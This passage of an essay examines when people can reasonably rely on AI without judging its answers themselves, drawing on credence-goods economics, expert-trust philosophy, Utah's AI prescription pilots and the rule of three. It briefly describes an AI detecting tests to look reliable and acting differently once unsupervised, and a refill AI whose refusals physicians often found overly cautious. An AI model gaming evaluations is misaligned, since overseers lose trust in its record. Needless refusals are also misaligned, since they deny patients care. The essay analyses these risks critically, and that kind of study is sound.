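Auditing is attractive for the recognition rule because users would no longer be the only judges of their own competence. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published rules for advanced AI that require a company to stop work if the people responsible can't show that they understand it. The auditors would need to be experts and have extensive access to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding auditors with such access.

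The audits would measure understanding, but a person can understand a false theory well. A physicist in 1880 could have given excellent answers about the aether, which does not exist. Auditors would also expect the least understanding of why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain this, yet a safety assessment depends heavily on it. Because each audit covers one piece of work, four teams could pass even if their tests relied on the same false assumption. Auditors could also examine the people who combined the findings and ask what would make all the findings wrong at once. To grade the answers, the auditors would need to know which shared assumptions are doubtful, and experts may disagree about that.

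## When is it safe to delegate without being able to recognize the answer?

People who couldn't judge an AI's safety research couldn't judge a surgeon's work either, yet they agree to operations and drive cars whose brakes a stranger has repaired. If people should only delegate to human experts when they can recognize a correct answer, most patients would have to refuse treatment. Unless people take foolish risks all the time, something other than recognition can make delegation reasonable.

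### Doctors and mechanics

Economists call repairs and medical treatments credence goods, meaning goods or services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving them. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). After a mechanic replaces an engine, the driver can see that the car runs again, but not whether a small adjustment would have worked as well.

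Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways to cheat such a customer: the mechanic can do too little, do more than the car needs, or charge for work never done. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Knowing some medicine, or living with someone who does, apparently protects people from unnecessary surgery.

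Other protections work without making the customer a better judge. A warranty gives the mechanic a reason to do enough work to fix the car. Doctors who don't sell the drugs they prescribe earn nothing extra by prescribing too many. Prices can also help. If a large repair costs the mechanic $400 and a small one $100, prices of $500 and $200 give the mechanic the same $100 profit on each. The mechanic then gains nothing by recommending the wrong repair, provided the customer can tell which one the mechanic carried out.

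*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested several protections for buyers in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Liability, which required sellers to provide something good enough to solve the buyer's problem, made the market work much better. Letting buyers verify which service they had received had a minor effect at best, although theory predicted it would be enough. Buyers who could keep track of how a particular seller had treated them fared little better than those who couldn't.

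In the experiment, liability made it impossible for sellers to do too little. To hold a seller liable, real customers have to notice the harm, work out who caused it and win in court. In their survey, Dulleck and Kerschbamer also set aside differences in experts' diagnostic ability and focus mainly on whether experts will be honest about what they find. An AI may simply be wrong, and the threat of a lawsuit reduces such errors only if it makes the company behind the AI more careful.

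### Reasons to trust an expert

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts can be rational. Suppose a doctor has good reasons to believe that a patient needs an operation, and the patient has good reasons to believe that the doctor has them. According to Hardwig, the patient then has good reason to believe it too, even if they can't follow the doctor's reasoning. Patients who insisted on working it out for themselves would probably reach a worse conclusion. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

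The patient still needs grounds for trusting this particular doctor. Alvin Goldman examined that problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other
- whether further experts agree
- what those who assess experts think of them, including their credentials
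- whether either expert has an interest in the answer
- how often each has been right before

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the most useful evidence of whether to trust them, because anybody may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can calculate when a solar eclipse will reach their town, but everyone there on the day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. He also warned against counting the experts on each side. If a hundred followers repeat whatever their guru says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. The same applies to ten copies of one AI model that give the same answer.

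John Wentworth doubts that people can outsource alignment research to AI, but he accepts that they hire experts successfully in other fields. In the discussion of his essay, he attributed much of this success to standardization. A simple will or mortgage needs little original thought, and other experts can tell to some extent when a colleague gets one wrong, even if clients can't. He expects custom work to go worse. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired somebody to write an app to track customers and got a slow, buggy one. The uncle could see that the app was slow, but he couldn't identify a competent developer in advance.

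A reader replied that a non-expert can pay for a result that anyone can see. President Kennedy wouldn't have needed to understand rockets to know whether astronauts had landed on the moon, and an ordinary clinical trial can show whether a vaccine works. This is a good answer for any task with a measurable result, but it doesn't help much with a legal opinion that no court will ever test.

### Which of these supports AI has

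An AI may handle more cases in a week than a doctor does in a career, so it can build a track record much faster. But developers often replace a model within months, and for most everyday uses nobody counts the failures. Goldman's first kind of evidence is also weak here, because laypeople tend to judge AI answers by fluency and length.

In some places, companies can be liable for harm caused by their AI. Utah lets companies try out AI products under temporary agreements that relax some state rules. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) covers Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments. It forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Under the agreement, the state does not endorse the product.

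Utah's draft law of 24 November 2026 would go further, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). If an AI acts before a clinician reviews its output, patients could sue whoever controls it for malpractice, as they could a doctor. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would have some protection if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error, but the developer and the hospital would not. The draft would therefore place much of the liability for errors that clinicians could not recognize on the organizations that choose and configure the AI.

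Liability can also make human checking worse. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but only 48.8% did when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to go along with the AI's flags even when they are wrong.

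For independent review, Utah's office has signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back (KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). Its agreement with Nolla also provides for state-vetted auditors. But when someone asks a general chatbot about a lease, no one reviews the answer, and no one knows how often the chatbot gets leases wrong.

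### What the rule would forbid

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested how AI suggestions affected the diagnoses of doctors at four levels of experience. Each of 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital diagnosed five patients, each with a different rare blood disease. They answered first from the admission record alone, then after seeing ChatGPT's ten most likely diagnoses, and again after seeing its reasoning.

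Seeing the list significantly improved the scores of the less experienced physicians and the senior doctors from other specialties, but not those of the blood specialists, who had started with higher scores. The four groups then no longer differed significantly, though with only seven people in each, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The reasoning added no significant benefit.

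If the recognition rule kept these less experienced physicians from using AI, only the specialists, who gained least, could use it. Some of the less experienced physicians probably did recognize the right diagnosis once they saw it on a list, even though they hadn't thought of it, and a defender of the rule could argue that it would therefore have let them use AI. But others may have copied the first entry, which would often have been correct. In an earlier test on 158 records, a slightly different version of ChatGPT included the correct diagnosis in 70.3% of its lists. Each list scored 1 if the correct diagnosis came first, ½ if it came second, ⅓ if it came third and so on, and the average score was 0.577. For the average to be that high, the correct diagnosis must have come first at least 45% of the time.

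When the list left out the correct diagnosis, physicians usually failed to improve and sometimes did worse. Yu and colleagues call these lists "biased" and estimate that they multiplied the odds of no improvement by 46, but the confidence interval, from 6 to almost 5,900, is so wide that the figure means little. Unsurprisingly, a list without the right answer doesn't help people find it. The practical questions are how often such lists occur and what happens to the patient next, and comparing outcomes with and without the AI can answer both.

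### Trials in place of the user's judgment

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI screened 900 diabetic patients for this damage without a specialist reviewing its verdicts on the spot. It detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of the patients without the damage. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 diabetic patients, 200 of whom have the damage. At the trial's rates, the AI will miss about 26 of them and send about 74 patients without the damage to a specialist. About 3.4% of the patients it clears will have the damage.

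A nurse who can't read a retinal image can still use those figures. Someone had to establish the right answer for the patients in the trial, but the clinic doesn't have to repeat that work for each new patient. It can decide whether 26 missed cases are acceptable, given how many people would otherwise go unscreened.

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammogram reading in about 106,000 women, looked for errors in a different way. AI support raised the number of cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and may have been missed at the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its standard for showing that AI support was no worse.

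These misses were discovered when the disease later became apparent, so nobody had to spot them on the original scans. However, the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. The result also justifies delegating only part of the radiologists' work, because no group relied on AI alone.

### Utah's acne pilot

Trials on this scale take years. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health instead lets patients use the product while evidence is collected. Since October 2026, adults in Utah have been able to get an AI-issued prescription for acne by photographing their faces and answering questions. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Physician review loosens in three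 stages, according to the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

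ASCO AI in Oncology gives slightly different details, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Utah's draft law would not count either of the later stages as "meaningful review", because the prescription reaches the patient before a physician sees it. That definition is reasonable for a patient who wants to know whether a doctor approved their own prescription. But reviewing prescriptions afterwards can show how often the AI goes wrong, even if physicians check only a random sample. From stage 2 onwards, patients have to rely on that record instead of a physician's prior approval.

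The 95% target is weaker evidence than it sounds because it measures how often reviewers agree with the AI, not how often the AI is correct. Suppose the reviewers accept every correct prescription and catch 44% of wrong ones, the same share that experts caught in the EduPanel study. They would agree with 95% of the AI's prescriptions even if 11% were wrong.

Disagreement doesn't always mean the AI was wrong, either. In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI assesses requests to renew any of 191 common medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. In the remaining cases, the first physician wanted more information, but a second usually thought it wasn't needed. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. These numbers come from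 the company's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

### What a clean record shows

The acne pilot also requires that no patient suffers a serious adverse event. How much this shows depends on the number of patients. If an AI fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

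$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This bound on the failure rate, called the rule of three, has 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were above it, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
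| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure in 3,000 cases would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

If none of 500 acne patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as one in 170, which nobody would accept for an acne cream. The main reason to expect a much lower rate is that doctors have used these treatments for decades and the AI can't prescribe anything else. The pilot adds a little to that evidence and would probably reveal a major fault.

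A case counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If reviewers notice a share *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). When they notice 44% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean cases support a failure rate below 0.23%. When they notice none, the cases don't support any bound. A track record is therefore evidence of reliability only if someone can recognize failures, though that person doesn't have to be the user and can do so later, when the failure has become obvious.

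### When a clean record misleads

The formula relies on future cases resembling past ones. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the model, but routine use hadn't revealed how weak its predictions were before outside researchers tested it. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who didn't, the model had assigned the higher risk to the patient who developed it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

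Even a small change in who uses a system can raise its failure rate well above the rate in its trial. Suppose an AI fails in 0.1% of cases like those in the trial but in 20% of cases of a kind the trial left out. If the omitted kind makes up 5% of its work, the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the trial rate. A new version of the model raises the same doubt, because the record of good results comes from the old version. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they are running.

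A track record must be very long to show that disasters are rare. If an AI runs a power grid for 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a major blackout, its record is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.1% per day, which would mean a 31% chance of a major blackout in the next year. Supporting a rate of one in a million per day would take about 8,000 years without a major blackout.

Counting only the harm done by prescriptions misses the harm done by refusing to renew them, so an AI that refused everyone would look perfectly safe. Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of the prescriptions, and physicians thought 31% of those refusals were overly cautious. They noticed because they were reviewing every case. Once they review only a sample, a patient who stops taking a blood-pressure drug after a refusal may never be recorded as an adverse event.

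A system may also behave differently when someone tests it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. More tests of the same kind would only have made the record look better. An AI that can tell it is being tested, perhaps from a file name, could produce a similarly misleading record. Reviewing random cases from real use helps, as long as the AI can't tell which ones reviewers will pick. But it won't reveal behaviour that appears only in a situation that hasn't come up yet, such as the AI's first chance to act without supervision.

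### Standing in for recognition

How long a record has to be depends on the harm a failure would do. Suppose each success brings a benefit *B* and each failure a harm *H*. Delegating is worthwhile on average if *H*/*B* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. Using the upper bound 3/*n* for *p*, this becomes

$$n>3\left(\frac{H}{B}+1\right)$$

The number of cases the user needs to see without a failure is about three times the ratio of the harm from a failure to the benefit from a success. If a failure does ten times as much harm as a success does good, 33 cases are enough. If it does a thousand times as much, the user needs about 3,000. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. No single percentage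 could be right for every task, because a false alarm may lead only to a blood test, while a missed case may lead to a death.

The formula compares delegating with leaving the task undone. Someone who could see a good doctor tomorrow should instead compare the AI's failures with the doctor's, and may need much stronger evidence before delegating than someone facing a three-month wait.

Reversibility reduces *H*, so the user needs a shorter record. For example, a patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream can stop using it. Outside review makes the record more believable and can reveal kinds of failure the company didn't count. Each of these must meet certain conditions before it can replace the user's own recognition.

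| Substitute | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Track record | Somebody could detect failures and counted them, for this version of the AI and for similar cases, over enough cases for the harm at stake |
| Reversibility | Somebody will notice a mistake before it does lasting harm, and can undo it cheaply |
| Outside review | The reviewers are competent, choose the cases themselves, and depend neither on the company nor on each other's opinions |

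The user still has to judge whether these conditions hold, but that is usually easier than judging the answer. A diabetic patient can ask whether anybody has tested the screening AI on people like them, and a nurse can look it up. But the reviewers may disagree. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which the state's AI office had approved. The board argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. A patient who can't tell whether the board or the office is right is in the position Goldman described. Both sides have interests in the outcome, since the office exists partly to help companies try out AI, and the board belongs to a profession whose work the AI would take over. The results of the independent review should be better evidence than either side's credentials.

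A company that wants to release a much more capable AI may have none of these substitutes. The new system has no record of its own, and its predecessor's record comes from a less capable system. If the AI could cause a catastrophe, the company can't count on undoing it. Outside reviewers can help, but they may share the company's assumptions about how such systems behave. For a decision like that, somebody still has to be able to tell a sound safety argument from a bad one.
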